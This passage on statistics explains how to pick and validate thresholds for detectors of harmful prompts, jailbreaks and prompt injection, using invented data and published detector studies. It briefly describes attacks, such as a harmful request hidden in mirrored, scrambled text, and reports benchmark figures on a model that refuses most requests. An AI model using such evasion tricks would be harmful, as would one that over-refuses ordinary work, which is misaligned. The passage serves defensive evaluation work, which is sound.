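Many analysts try a fixed grid of thresholds instead, and a coarse grid can miss the best one. A grid in steps of 0.5 includes 2.0, which flags the same prompts as 1.95, but nothing equivalent to 1.75 or 2.25. On that grid, J appears to have a single peak, and the best F1 is 0.737 instead of 0.762. A grid can also stop too early. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) tests nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and the best model reaches a perfect J of 1.00 at 0.1. Because the grid stops there, the results don't show how much lower the threshold could go before false alarms began.

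A very fine grid makes a choice of threshold look more stable than it is. With steps of 0.01, thirty grid points share the top J in the invented data, but they divide the prompts in only three ways. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed Jev, a model that returns the probability that a prompt is harmful, in front of a small Qwen language model. In one version, Jev also reviewed some of the replies. They swept three thresholds together in steps of 0.01, found that several combinations tied for the best result, and took the surrounding region of good settings as a sign of some flexibility. Part of that flexibility may come from the grid. Of the 774 prompts that the Qwen model answered when unfiltered, only 79 had Jev scores between 0.30 and 0.90, or about 1.3 per step, so neighbouring settings often lead to almost the same decisions.

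Software packages also differ in how they set and apply thresholds. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020), in *cutpointr*, compared several R packages and found that some flag scores at or above the threshold, while others flag only scores above it. Some return observed scores as thresholds, and others return midpoints. Thiele and Hirschfeld point out that these details matter in small data sets. In the invented data, 1.90 is halfway between the category means and is also the score of one benign prompt. Flagging scores at or above 1.90 gives a J of 0.40, and flagging only scores above it gives 0.50.

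### Three thresholds with the same J

Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, reaches its maximum of 0.50 at three thresholds. The true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.3 at a threshold of 1.75, 0.7 and 0.2 at 1.95, and 0.6 and 0.1 at 2.25. Raising the threshold from 1.75 to 2.25 increases the number of missed harmful prompts from two to four and reduces the number of false alarms from three to one.

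An analyst who picks among the tied thresholds after seeing the results could truthfully report a detector that catches 80 percent of harmful prompts, or one that flags only 10 percent of benign prompts. If the analyst doesn't pick, the result depends on the search order. A program that keeps the first best value returns 1.75 if it searches upwards and 2.25 if it searches downwards. Rounding errors can also break the tie, since a computer may calculate 0.7 − 0.2 as slightly less than 0.5. The analyst therefore has to fix a tie-break rule before the sweep. For example, choosing the tied threshold with the fewest false positives gives 2.25, while choosing the one with the highest F1 gives 1.75.

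Near-ties also occur in real data with far more prompts. On the 450 XSTest prompts, Cognetti and Krishnamachari's single-threshold filter let through answers to 7.5 percent of unsafe prompts and blocked or refused 10.8 percent of safe ones at a threshold of 0.50. At 0.765, the figures were 14.5 and 4.0 percent. J is 0.817 at the lower threshold and 0.815 at the higher one. Adding the 520 AdvBench prompts, nearly all of which the filter stops at either threshold, raises J to 0.87 and 0.91, respectively. The higher threshold now looks clearly better, although the filter handles every XSTest prompt as before. This happens because J depends on how easy the unsafe prompts are to stop, even though it doesn't depend on how many there are.

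### What each criterion rewards

J gives equal weight to the two rates. Flagging everything and flagging nothing both score zero, so a detector that is strict but can't tell the two classes apart scores close to zero. *RefusalBench* (2026) applies J to refusals of biology requests, counting refusals of dual-use requests as true positives and refusals of benign ones as false positives. Kimi K2.6 refuses 94.6 percent of all prompts but has a J of only 0.038, compared with 0.671 for Claude Opus 4.5.

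**Accuracy** is the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so the same three thresholds tie, each with an accuracy of 0.75.

**F1** combines the true positive rate, which researchers in this field often call recall, with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful. Its general form is

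$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

where $TP$ counts the harmful prompts flagged, $FN$ the harmful prompts missed and $FP$ the benign prompts flagged. F1 sets β to 1. It prefers 1.75 to the other two tied thresholds, by 0.762 to 0.737 and 0.706.

F1 does not count benign prompts that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, so it can stay high despite many false alarms. The threshold of 0.85 flags seven of the ten benign prompts, yet it has a slightly higher F1 than the threshold of 1.95. Flagging all twenty prompts would still give an F1 of 0.667. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that when a score carries no information, flagging everything maximises expected F1. They saw this effect while assigning 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles. When they chose thresholds to maximise the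 average F1 across labels, the system assigned several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents.

F1 also depends on which category counts as positive. With benign prompts as the positive category, the highest F1 is 0.783, at a threshold of 2.25. Macro-F1, the average of the two versions, gives a tie between thresholds of 1.75 and 1.95. Readers can't tell which version the analyst used if a report gives only "F1".

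In the denominator of **F-beta**, a missed harmful prompt weighs β² times as much as a false alarm, so it counts four times as much when β = 2 and one twenty-fifth as much when β = 0.2. On the invented data, F2 is highest at a threshold of 0.85, which catches every harmful prompt but flags seven benign ones, while F0.2 is highest at 3.00, which flags no benign prompts but misses seven harmful ones.

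**Expected cost** states the trade-off directly. If π is the share of harmful prompts, $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing one and $c_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm, the average cost per prompt is

$$\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,c_{\text{false}}\,\text{FPR}$$

Minimising this is the same as maximising

$$\text{TPR} - k\,\text{FPR}, \qquad k = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}$$

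J is the special case k = 1. In the invented data, the best threshold is 0.85 for k below 0.5, 1.75 for k between 0.5 and 1, 2.25 for k between 1 and 3, and 3.00 for k above 3. No value of k makes 1.95 the single best threshold, because its two rates are halfway between those of 1.75 and 2.25. The hard part is agreeing on how much each kind of error matters, but every other criterion also implies a trade-off between misses and false alarms, and the analyst may not notice what it is.

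### From a balanced batch to real traffic

Test batches often contain about as many harmful prompts as benign ones, but harmful prompts may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose they make up 1 percent of traffic and the detector keeps the true and false positive rates it had on the twenty prompts. Of every 10,000 prompts, 100 are harmful. At a threshold of 1.75, the detector catches 80 of them and flags 2,970 benign prompts. At 2.25, it catches 60 and flags 990 benign prompts.

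J doesn't change, because each of its rates uses only one category, but accuracy, F1 and cost all do. The cost in the table counts each missed harmful prompt as 10 and each false alarm as 1.

| Threshold | Accuracy, 50% harmful | Accuracy, 1% harmful | F1, 1% harmful | Cost per prompt, 50% harmful | Cost per prompt, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.650 | 0.307 | 0.028 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
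| 1.35 | 0.700 | 0.504 | 0.035 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 1.75 | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.051 | 1.15 | 0.32 |
| 1.95 | 0.750 | 0.799 | 0.065 | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| 2.25 | 0.750 | 0.897 | 0.104 | 2.05 | 0.14 |
| 3.00 | 0.650 | 0.993 | 0.462 | 3.50 | 0.07 |

With the same weights for misses and false alarms, the threshold with the lowest weighted error moves from 0.85 to 3.00. The F1 order of the three tied thresholds reverses, with 2.25 now above 1.75. J would be the right criterion for this traffic only if a missed harmful prompt counted 99 times as much as a false alarm.

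The last row makes the threshold look better than the data justify. Its false positive rate is set to zero because none of the ten benign prompts scored above 3.00, but the Wilson interval for 0 in 10 extends to 28 percent. If the true rate were just 0.4 percent, flagging nothing would be more accurate than using this threshold. Flagging nothing is 99 percent accurate when 1 percent of prompts are harmful, so accuracy is a poor criterion for rare harms.

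The difference between maximizing F1 and minimizing cost is clearest when the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that 30 percent of prompts with a score of 0.3 are harmful. With the costs above, cost is lowest when the detector flags every prompt whose probability is at least 1/11, or about 0.09, regardless of the other prompts. Lipton and colleagues prove that the best threshold for F1 is half of the highest F1 the detector can reach, which depends on the whole batch. In their example, an item with a probability of 0.1 is classified as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where everything else has a probability of 0.5, the threshold is about 1/3, and the same item is classified as negative. It seems odd for a safety filter's decision about one request to depend on what other people asked.

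### The best J for a given effect size

For normal scores with equal spread, d determines the best possible J. Raising the threshold slightly improves J as long as it passes more benign than harmful scores, in proportion to the size of each category. The improvement stops where the two bell curves cross, which is halfway between the means. That point is d/2 standard deviations from each mean, so the true positive rate is Φ(d/2), the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(d/2), and

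$$J_{\max} = 2\,\Phi(d/2) - 1$$

For d = 1.14, the highest possible J is 0.43, a little below the 0.50 from the sweep on the twenty prompts. For d = 2, far above what Cohen called "large", the highest J is 0.68, and the threshold still misclassifies 16 percent of each category. A J of 0.90 requires a d of about 3.3.

When harmful prompts are rare, most flags can be wrong even if d is very large. With d = 3, a threshold halfway between the two group means catches 93 percent of harmful prompts and flags 7 percent of benign ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, that gives about 93 correct flags and 660 false alarms, so roughly seven in eight flags are wrong.

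The formula fails when the spreads differ. In the earlier example where jailbreak scores had three times the spread of safe ones, d was 0.89 for equal numbers of prompts, so the formula gives a J of 0.35. The best single threshold reaches 0.50, because a threshold just above most of the safe scores still flags more than half of the widely spread jailbreaks.

In that example, the wide jailbreak curve crosses the narrow safe curve twice, so prompts with unusually low scores are also more likely to be jailbreaks than safe. A single threshold is therefore not the best rule. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that if the score ranks prompts by their true probability of being harmful, some single threshold achieves the best possible F-beta.

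### How recent detectors choose

Published detectors use most of these criteria. Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, trained a classifier on a model's activations to block harmful prompts, and chose the threshold that maximised F0.2 on validation data, to avoid refusing harmless requests. On a small Qwen model, the defence caused no refusals on four sets of harmless questions. It cut the success rate of malware requests from 91 to 4 percent, but that of prompt-injection attacks only from 50 to 41 percent. Some missed attacks are to be expected when the criterion gives misses so little weight, though the classifier may simply be worse at recognising prompt injections. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper gives the chosen threshold as 0.88 in one place and 0.59 in another, so it is unclear which produced the results.

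In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) combined nine small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of attacks. For each classifier, they chose the threshold that maximised F1 on its own calibration data, then shifted its scores so that the threshold fell at 0.5. For each prompt, they averaged the shifted scores of a random subset of the classifiers. On data from new sources, the system had an F1 of 0.757, missed 34.2 percent of malicious prompts and flagged 30.7 percent of benign ones.

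Those rates give a J of only 0.35. If all three figures come from the same pool of prompts, about 79 percent of the pool was malicious. The figures for an improved version of the system give almost the same share. Flagging every prompt in such a pool would give an F1 of 0.88, well above 0.757. The system may still be useful, since it lets most benign prompts through, but F1 on this mix is a poor measure of that usefulness.

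For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 5 for misses, 2 for false positives on hard negatives (benign prompts easily mistaken for attacks), and 50 for false positives on data sets that test for overtriggering. Because the weights apply to rates, they must reflect both how common each kind of prompt is and how serious each error is. With one data set of each kind, and ignoring the hard negatives, the weights correspond to k = 10. If 1 percent of traffic were harmful, that would mean treating a miss as about ten times as serious as a false positive.

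*Steer-to-Detect* (2026), on detecting machine-written text, describes J as an option for balancing the trade-off, but notes that it doesn't target a particular error rate. The paper's main method instead sets the threshold to meet a false positive limit.

### The whole curve or one point

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For the invented data it has 21 points, from flagging nothing in the lower left corner to flagging everything in the upper right. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.80. J is a point's height above the diagonal, so the three tied thresholds are points at the same height above that line.

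Showing the whole curve lets readers who weigh false alarms and misses differently, or who have different traffic, pick their own threshold. It also makes comparisons between detectors fairer, because a detector can score worse at one threshold only because its developers preferred fewer false alarms. In the invented data, the curve shows the tie, which readers would not see if given only a J of 0.50.

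Developers can reply that a filter has to flag a prompt or let it through, so it needs one threshold. The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested a detector for attacks on models that accept images as well as text. One attack hides a harmful request in mirrored text and scrambled words. For this attack on the LLaVA model, the detector's AUC was 0.96, but it caught none of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The researchers chose a threshold that about 10 percent of safe calibration inputs exceeded, and the F1 at that threshold was 0.955. The result at 1 percent depends on only a few safe inputs, but an operator who could tolerate only 1 percent false positives would learn nothing useful from the AUC or the F1.

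This example counts more against relying on a single summary number, whether AUC or F1, than against plotting the curve, which would have shown the collapse at its left edge. The developers' stronger point is that plotting a curve doesn't commit them to a threshold, so anyone can choose a flattering one afterwards. *AERIC* (2026), on detecting harmful dialogue from a model's activations, uses threshold-free measures for its headline comparison and a threshold fixed on separate calibration data to test when the detector triggers. An analyst with a few hundred prompts can do both in one plot by drawing the curve and marking the point selected by a rule stated in advance. With ten prompts per category, each step on the curve is a single prompt, so a table of counts for every threshold takes little more space than the plot.

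## Why a swept threshold does worse on new prompts

The J of 0.50 from the sweep is apparent performance, because the sweep used the same twenty prompts to choose the threshold and to measure J. J would probably be lower on new prompts from the same sources, and the expected drop is called the sweep's optimism.

Part of the J of 0.50 at a threshold of 2.25 is luck. One harmful prompt scored 2.3, just above the threshold, and one benign prompt scored 2.2, just below it. If the two scores had been swapped, J at 2.25 would have been 0.30, and the sweep would have chosen a different threshold where the luck was better.

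This happens with any metric and any criterion that averages over prompts. Let $\hat J(c)$ be the J that a batch shows at threshold $c$, and $J(c)$ the J at the same threshold over unlimited new prompts. Let $\hat c$ be the threshold the sweep picks and $c^*$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J(\hat c)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat J(c^*)] \;=\; J(c^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[J(\hat c)]$$

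On its own batch, the swept threshold does at least as well as the true best threshold, because the sweep tried that one too. On new prompts, it can't beat the true best threshold on average. If the invented scores came from normal distributions with a true d of 1.14, the true best threshold would average 0.43. Swept thresholds would average more than 0.43 on the batches used to pick them and less than 0.43 on new prompts.

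### What a sweep finds in pure noise

Optimism is easiest to calculate for a metric with no signal, because every threshold then has a true J of zero. We can go through the scores from highest to lowest, taking one step up for each harmful prompt and one step down for each benign one. With $n$ prompts in each category, this walk returns to its starting height after $2n$ steps. The height at any point is the number of harmful prompts minus the number of benign prompts that a threshold there would flag. The best J is the walk's highest point divided by $n$. In the invented data, the walk reaches a height of 5 three times, once for each tied threshold.

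Without a signal, all $\binom{2n}{n}$ orders of the two categories are equally likely. A standard counting argument, the reflection principle, shows that $\binom{2n}{n+k}$ of them reach a height of $k$ or more, so

$$P\!\left(\text{best } J \ge \tfrac{k}{n}\right) = \binom{2n}{n+k}\Big/\binom{2n}{n}$$

Adding up these probabilities for $k$ from 1 to $n$ gives the expected highest point, and dividing by $n$ gives the expected best J:

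$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best } J] = \frac{1}{2n}\left(\frac{4^n}{\binom{2n}{n}} - 1\right)$$

| Prompts per category | Expected best J from noise | J that noise reaches at most 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

For large batches, the expected value is about $0.89/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. When the threshold is swept on ten prompts per category, a worthless metric will, on average, seem to classify 62 percent of them correctly.

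The formula assumes that no scores are tied and that the analyst decided beforehand that high scores mean harmful. A sweep that may also flag low scores is more likely to find a threshold that performs well by chance. F1 and weighted cost have no equally simple formula, but shuffling the labels and repeating the sweep a few thousand times gives the same information.

Subtracting 0.23 from the observed 0.50 would probably overcorrect. In pure noise, thresholds anywhere in the list have a similar chance of scoring highest. With a real signal, only those near the best threshold have much chance, so picking the highest score usually inflates the result less.

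### Three p-values from the same twenty prompts

An analyst might test whether harmful prompts exceed the chosen threshold more often than benign ones. Fisher's exact test holds the number of flagged prompts fixed and calculates the probability of finding at least the observed number of harmful prompts among them by chance. The one-sided p-value is 0.035 at thresholds of 1.75 and 1.95, and 0.029 at 2.25.

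Those values would be valid for a threshold fixed before anyone saw the scores. For a swept threshold, we need the probability that a sweep over noise reaches a J of 0.50 at some threshold. The walk formula gives $\binom{20}{15}/\binom{20}{10}$ = 15,504/184,756 = 0.084. This calculation is the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Allowing the sweep to flag low scores as well raises the probability to 0.17.

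The t test on the two means gives a two-sided p-value of 0.02, or 0.01 one-sided. The same prompts therefore support a difference between the categories better than they support a threshold, because the t test uses the distances between all the scores, while the best J depends only on their order and is measured at a single cutoff. An analyst could reasonably report the gap as evidence of a difference and add that a J of 0.50 is within the range produced by sweeping thresholds over noise.

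### How large the optimism is in real data

Medicine has the most direct evidence, since researchers there have chosen cut-offs on small samples for decades. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the optimism on real scores in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies in which 44,503 people had filled in a depression questionnaire and had a diagnostic interview. About 10 percent had major depression. Treating the pool as the population, they found that a cut-off of 8 maximised J. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and swept the cut-off in each sample.

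With 100 people per sample, the best-scoring cut-off ranged from 2 to 21. In 17 percent of samples it was exactly 8, and in 45 percent it was between 7 and 9. With 1,000 people, it still ranged from 5 to 11. Sensitivity, the medical name for the true positive rate, came out too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 people, 4.9 with 200, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, stayed within one percentage point of the true value. Levis and colleagues point out that most samples contained far fewer people with depression than without, so chance affected the sensitivity estimates more. A sample of 100 has about ten people with depression, roughly as many as there are harmful prompts in the invented data.

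Applying the cut-off of 8 to every sample, without a sweep, gave average sensitivity and specificity within a point of the population values at all four sample sizes. Small samples therefore made the estimates noisier but did not raise them on average, so the upward bias came from selecting the threshold. Even among samples whose sweep chose 8, sensitivity was still too high on average. The estimate can be inflated even when the sweep finds the right threshold, because a sample in which a threshold scores best also tends to overstate its performance.

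The figures probably understate optimism as defined here, because the comparison was with the best cut-off in the population, the middle term of the inequality above. A badly chosen cut-off would do worse than that on new people.

Researchers mistake chance differences between cut-offs for real ones. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 accuracy studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76 percent found a best cut-off different from the standard one. Of those, 40 percent recommended their own cut-off for the population they had studied. The best cut-offs in the resampled studies varied just as much, although every sample came from one population. Thiele and Hirschfeld cite Altman and colleagues, who found in 1994 that studies of breast cancer markers had reached highly conflicting "optimal" cut-offs. Two teams that sweep the same safety metric on different batches should also expect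 different cut-offs, and don't need a difference between their models to explain them.

Most earlier work on this bias used simulated scores. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* cites one such study, by Leeflang and colleagues in 2008, as finding that data-driven cut-offs bias both rates, particularly in small samples. In a resampling study of a postnatal depression questionnaire with 13,255 participants, sensitivity was 7 points too high with samples of 100 and 1 point with samples of 1,000, which is close to what Levis and colleagues found.

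### Leaving out one prompt at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation tests a threshold on prompts that were not used to choose it, as cross-fitting does for a direction. The analyst sweeps thresholds on nineteen of the twenty prompts, applies the best one to the remaining prompt, and repeats this with each prompt left out in turn.

On the invented data, the best threshold is 1.75 in nine of the twenty sweeps, 2.25 in nine and 1.95 in two. There are no ties, because each sweep has nine prompts in one category and ten in the other, so the two rates change in unequal steps. Applied to the left-out prompts, these thresholds flag six of the ten harmful ones and three of the ten benign ones. Accuracy falls from 15 out of 20 to 13 out of 20, and J falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

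This estimate may well be too low. If the scores were normal with a true d of 1.14, each of the three thresholds would have a true J between 0.40 and 0.43. What went wrong is visible in the four prompts between 1.75 and 2.25:

| Prompt left out | Threshold from the other nineteen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 1.8 | 1.95 | Missed |
| Benign, 1.9 | 1.75 | Flagged |
| Harmful, 2.0 | 2.25 | Missed |
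| Benign, 2.2 | 1.95 | Flagged |

The sweep gets all four prompts wrong, although any one of the three thresholds, kept fixed, would get two of them right. The three thresholds tie on the full batch, and removing one prompt is enough to break the tie. A threshold above 1.8 misses the harmful prompt at 1.8. Removing that prompt removes the error, so the sweep picks a higher threshold and then misses the prompt when it is tested. Similarly, the sweep picks a lower threshold when the benign prompt at 1.9 is removed, and so flags it. The other sixteen prompts get the same result from all three thresholds, so they don't offset these errors.

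On average, leave-one-out does much better than this. For a metric with no signal, it gives the correct expected J of zero, provided that ties between flagging everything and flagging nothing are broken evenly, while the plain sweep gives 0.23. But leave-one-out estimates vary widely from batch to batch. Even if the twenty results were independent, a J of 0.30 would have a standard error of about 0.21, so the invented data can't show whether the optimism is 0.20, 0.05 or nothing.

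### Splits, nested rounds and the bootstrap

A held-out split, as described earlier for directions, is the easiest design to explain and the least prone to mistakes. It is hardly usable with ten prompts per category, because five would be used to choose the threshold and only five would be left to test it. J could then only change in steps of 0.2, with a standard error of roughly 0.27. With 100 held-out prompts per category, the standard error is about 0.06, and the design's simplicity justifies the lost data.

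Held-out prompts are an independent test of a threshold only if nobody uses the result to adjust it. An analyst who is unhappy with Youden's J on those prompts, changes the threshold and tests again is sweeping the threshold on the test set, only more slowly.

Cross-validation with five or ten folds works like leave-one-out but removes a larger group each time. It is enough when the threshold is the only choice. If the analyst is also choosing between metrics, say three ways of scoring the same replies, then picking the metric with the best cross-validated J and reporting that J brings the optimism back, since the winner is again partly the luckiest. Nested cross-validation avoids this. An outer loop removes a prompt for testing. An inner loop runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining prompts to choose the metric, and a sweep on those prompts then sets its threshold. Only the outer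 results count. For twenty prompts and three metrics, the inner loops take 20 × 19 × 3 = 1,140 sweeps, which a laptop finishes almost at once. (A direction fitted to the prompts has to be refitted inside both loops.)

The bootstrap can estimate the optimism directly:

1. Draw a resample from each category and sweep it. Record the threshold and its J in the resample.
2. Apply that threshold to the original twenty prompts and record the J there.
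3. Subtract the second J from the first. Average the differences over a thousand or more resamples.
4. Subtract this average from the apparent J of 0.50.

The resample that gave a d of 1.43 in the earlier bootstrap example has a best J of 0.60, at thresholds of 1.75 and 2.35. The tie is broken in favor of fewer false positives, which gives 2.35. On the original prompts, that threshold flags five harmful prompts and one benign one, for a J of 0.40, so this resample contributes 0.20 to the estimate of optimism. If the average over all resamples were also 0.20, the corrected J would be 0.30.

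The correction tends to be too small, because the original twenty prompts include every prompt in the resample and so aren't a fresh test. Thiele and Hirschfeld use a stricter version, which tests each threshold only on the prompts its resample missed, about 37 percent of the data on average. In the example above, the resample missed three prompts per category, and a threshold of 2.35 flags one from each, for a J of zero. A single resample gives almost no information, so again the average matters. This version tends to underestimate performance, because each threshold is chosen from fewer distinct prompts than the final one will be. Thiele and Hirschfeld accept this as the conservative choice, and add that the estimates are usually more pessimistic but less variable than those from k-fold cross-validation.

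Their worked example shows what to expect from a larger sample with a strong signal. Among 532 people, 36 of whom had attempted suicide, sweeping the threshold on a screening questionnaire gave a J of 0.75. The median J was 0.76 within the resamples and 0.72 on the people left out of them.

Repeated cross-validation or the bootstrap seems sensible for batches like the invented one. With several hundred prompts, either method improves only slightly on a plain split and gives readers more to check.

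### Smoother thresholds, and an interval for the threshold

These methods all measure how much worse the threshold does on new prompts, but they don't change it. Choosing the threshold with a rule that is less sensitive to individual prompts can reduce this drop in performance. For roughly normal scores, one such rule puts the threshold where the two categories' curves cross, which a formula gives from the means and standard deviations alone. For the invented data, that point is 1.95, or 1.90 if both categories share one standard deviation. Changing one prompt's score from 2.3 to 2.1 shifts these values slightly but could move a swept threshold by half a point.

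Thiele and Hirschfeld compared seven ways of choosing a threshold for J in 108 simulated scenarios, with 10,000 samples in each. On normal data, the plain sweep needed 1,000 observations to get as close to the best threshold as the normal formula did with 30. On skewed data, the normal formula converged on the wrong threshold. The best methods there were smoothing the curve of J against the threshold before taking its peak, and averaging the thresholds chosen in many bootstrap resamples. Averaging did better when samples were small and separation was weak, as in most small safety batches.

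*Optimum binary cut-off threshold of a diagnostic test* reports a similar trade-off. In its simulations, thresholds from a fitted distribution varied least but were consistently too high in all but the best-separated scenario, while maximising J gave the smallest bias but more variation. With ten prompts per category, accepting some bias for a more stable threshold seems reasonable. A smoothed threshold still needs validation, however, because its apparent performance is measured on the same prompts used to fit the curves.

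A report that gives a threshold to two decimals should also give an interval for it, whichever rule was used to choose it. The interval is simple to calculate for the midpoint between two means. Here the midpoint is 1.90, and its standard error is half that of the gap between the means, 0.392/2 = 0.196. With the t multiplier of 2.10, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.49 to 2.31. The detector would flag five of the ten benign prompts at the lower end of that interval and one at the upper end.

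A swept threshold has no such formula. The usual approach is to repeat the sweep in each bootstrap resample and list the selected thresholds. In Thiele and Hirschfeld's example, the sweep selected a threshold of 2 in 777 of 1,000 resamples, and the middle 90 percent of selected thresholds ranged from 1 to 4. Listing each threshold with its frequency is more informative than giving two percentiles, because the selected thresholds often form separate clusters with nothing between them. The list is still only a rough guide, because the error of a swept threshold shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root, and the ordinary bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee for estimates of that kind.

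A detector's best threshold can vary widely between training runs while its performance stays stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, evaluated detectors for prompt injection, which is text meant to override the instructions a model has been given. They trained one detector, based on the DeBERTa language model, five times with different random seeds. Each time, they swept thresholds in steps of 0.002 to find the best F1 on 3,989 validation prompts. The best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, yet F1 on separate test prompts was about 0.988 in all five runs, with a standard deviation below 0.001. Almost any threshold separated those prompts well, so the sweep was choosing between equivalent settings. In the invented data, several prompts lie between 1.75 and 2.25, so the choice of threshold within that range matters. A report that gives an interval for the threshold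 therefore also needs to give the true and false positive rates at both ends.

### When the new prompts are of another kind

Testing a swept threshold on held-out prompts corrects the sweep's overestimate of performance, but only for prompts from the same sources. The test doesn't measure performance on prompts from other sources, where performance can drop by far more than the sweep had inflated it.

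In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) describe a detector for attacks in text and images. It uses a prompt's activations to find the most similar training examples and calculates what share of them were malicious. Following standard practice, they used about 65,000 examples for training, more than 20,000 separate validation examples for choosing the settings and the threshold, and roughly 2,550 for testing. For each model, they chose the setting that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1 percent of benign validation prompts, and froze it before the test.

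On the test data, the version for Google's Gemma-3 flagged 6 percent of benign texts, sixty times the 0.1 percent limit. The version for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 flagged 11 percent of benign images but only 0.5 percent of benign texts. The 14,292 benign validation texts were enough to estimate a rate of 0.1 percent quite precisely, so optimism can't explain the result for Gemma-3. However, 14,042 of them came from one test of academic knowledge, while the benign test texts came from three other collections, two of which produced most of the false alarms. Azov and colleagues treat the limit as a rule for selecting settings, not as a promise about test data.

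For the Phi-3.5 images, the search itself may have contributed. It tried 175 combinations of settings on a validation set with only 1,000 benign images, and chose a threshold of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Azov and colleagues instead reused settings chosen jointly for two models and tuned only the threshold, the result was a threshold of 0.68. That version flagged none of the 460 benign test images, and F1 rose from 0.96 to 0.99. On images with Gemma-3, however, the full search did better, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.71.

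Shire and Kim looked for this kind of failure by keeping all paraphrases of a prompt in the same split and building a set of hard benign prompts. Of these, 872 came from public collections of chats and instructions and touched on security, system prompts or similar topics without attacking anything. With thresholds tuned for F1, the DeBERTa detector flagged 1.3 percent of ordinary benign prompts and 32.8 percent of these. Shire and Kim emphasize that they built the hard set as a stress test, so the 32.8 percent does not predict the false positive rate in ordinary traffic.

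A better threshold would not have solved the problem. Shire and Kim swept the whole range of thresholds for each of the three detectors they trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10 percent of the hard benign prompts from public sources. With F1 at that level, the lowest flagging rate for the DeBERTa detector was 22.6 percent on average. In the training run whose scores they examined, about a third of all the hard benign prompts scored above 0.9, in the same range as real attacks.

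They also added 419 purpose-written hard benign prompts to the training data. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate fell from 48 to 0.1 percent on other purpose-written prompts held out from training, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 percent on prompts from public collections. A team that had held out only purpose-written prompts would have wrongly concluded that the added data had nearly eliminated false positives.

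## Setting a threshold to a false positive limit

An operator who already knows how many false alarms are tolerable can fix the false positive rate at, say, 5 percent, instead of sweeping thresholds to compare missed harmful prompts with false alarms. The analyst then scores a calibration set of benign prompts and sets the threshold so that 5 percent of the scores lie at or above it. With 200 calibration prompts, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

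This threshold does not depend on the harmful prompts, so the share of them it flags is a fair estimate of the true positive rate, without the upward bias that a sweep produces.

The invented data has too few benign prompts for a 5 percent false positive limit. If the threshold must be one of the ten benign scores, the strictest choice is the highest, 2.9. This threshold flags one of the ten benign prompts, a false positive rate of 10 percent, and three of the ten harmful prompts.

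### Why the true rate still varies

Ten flags in 200 calibration prompts is 5 percent, but another 200 prompts would have given a different threshold. We can work out how much the true false positive rate varies without knowing how the scores are distributed.

For each benign prompt, take the share of all benign prompts that score at least as high. This share is near 0 for the highest-scoring prompts and near 1 for the lowest. If no scores are tied, the share for a randomly drawn benign prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A calibration set of 200 prompts is therefore equivalent to 200 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true false positive rate at the tenth-highest score is the tenth-smallest of those numbers. For the $r$-th highest of $n$ scores,

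$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(r,\; n-r+1), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{r}{n+1}$$

The result depends only on ranks, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so it applies equally to a good detector and a useless one. With 10 of 200 prompts at or above the threshold, the false positive rate follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution, with a mean of 4.98 percent and a 95 percent range of 2.4 to 8.4 percent. With 2 of 200, for a 1 percent limit, the range is 0.1 to 2.8 percent, so one team could flag one benign prompt in a thousand while another team following the same procedure flags one in 36.

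The true rate at the tenth-highest score exceeds 5 percent in about 45 percent of calibration sets. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets with about 500 scores per category. For each, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed rate at or below 5 percent. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5 percent. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, because it also targets 5 percent with no margin for error.

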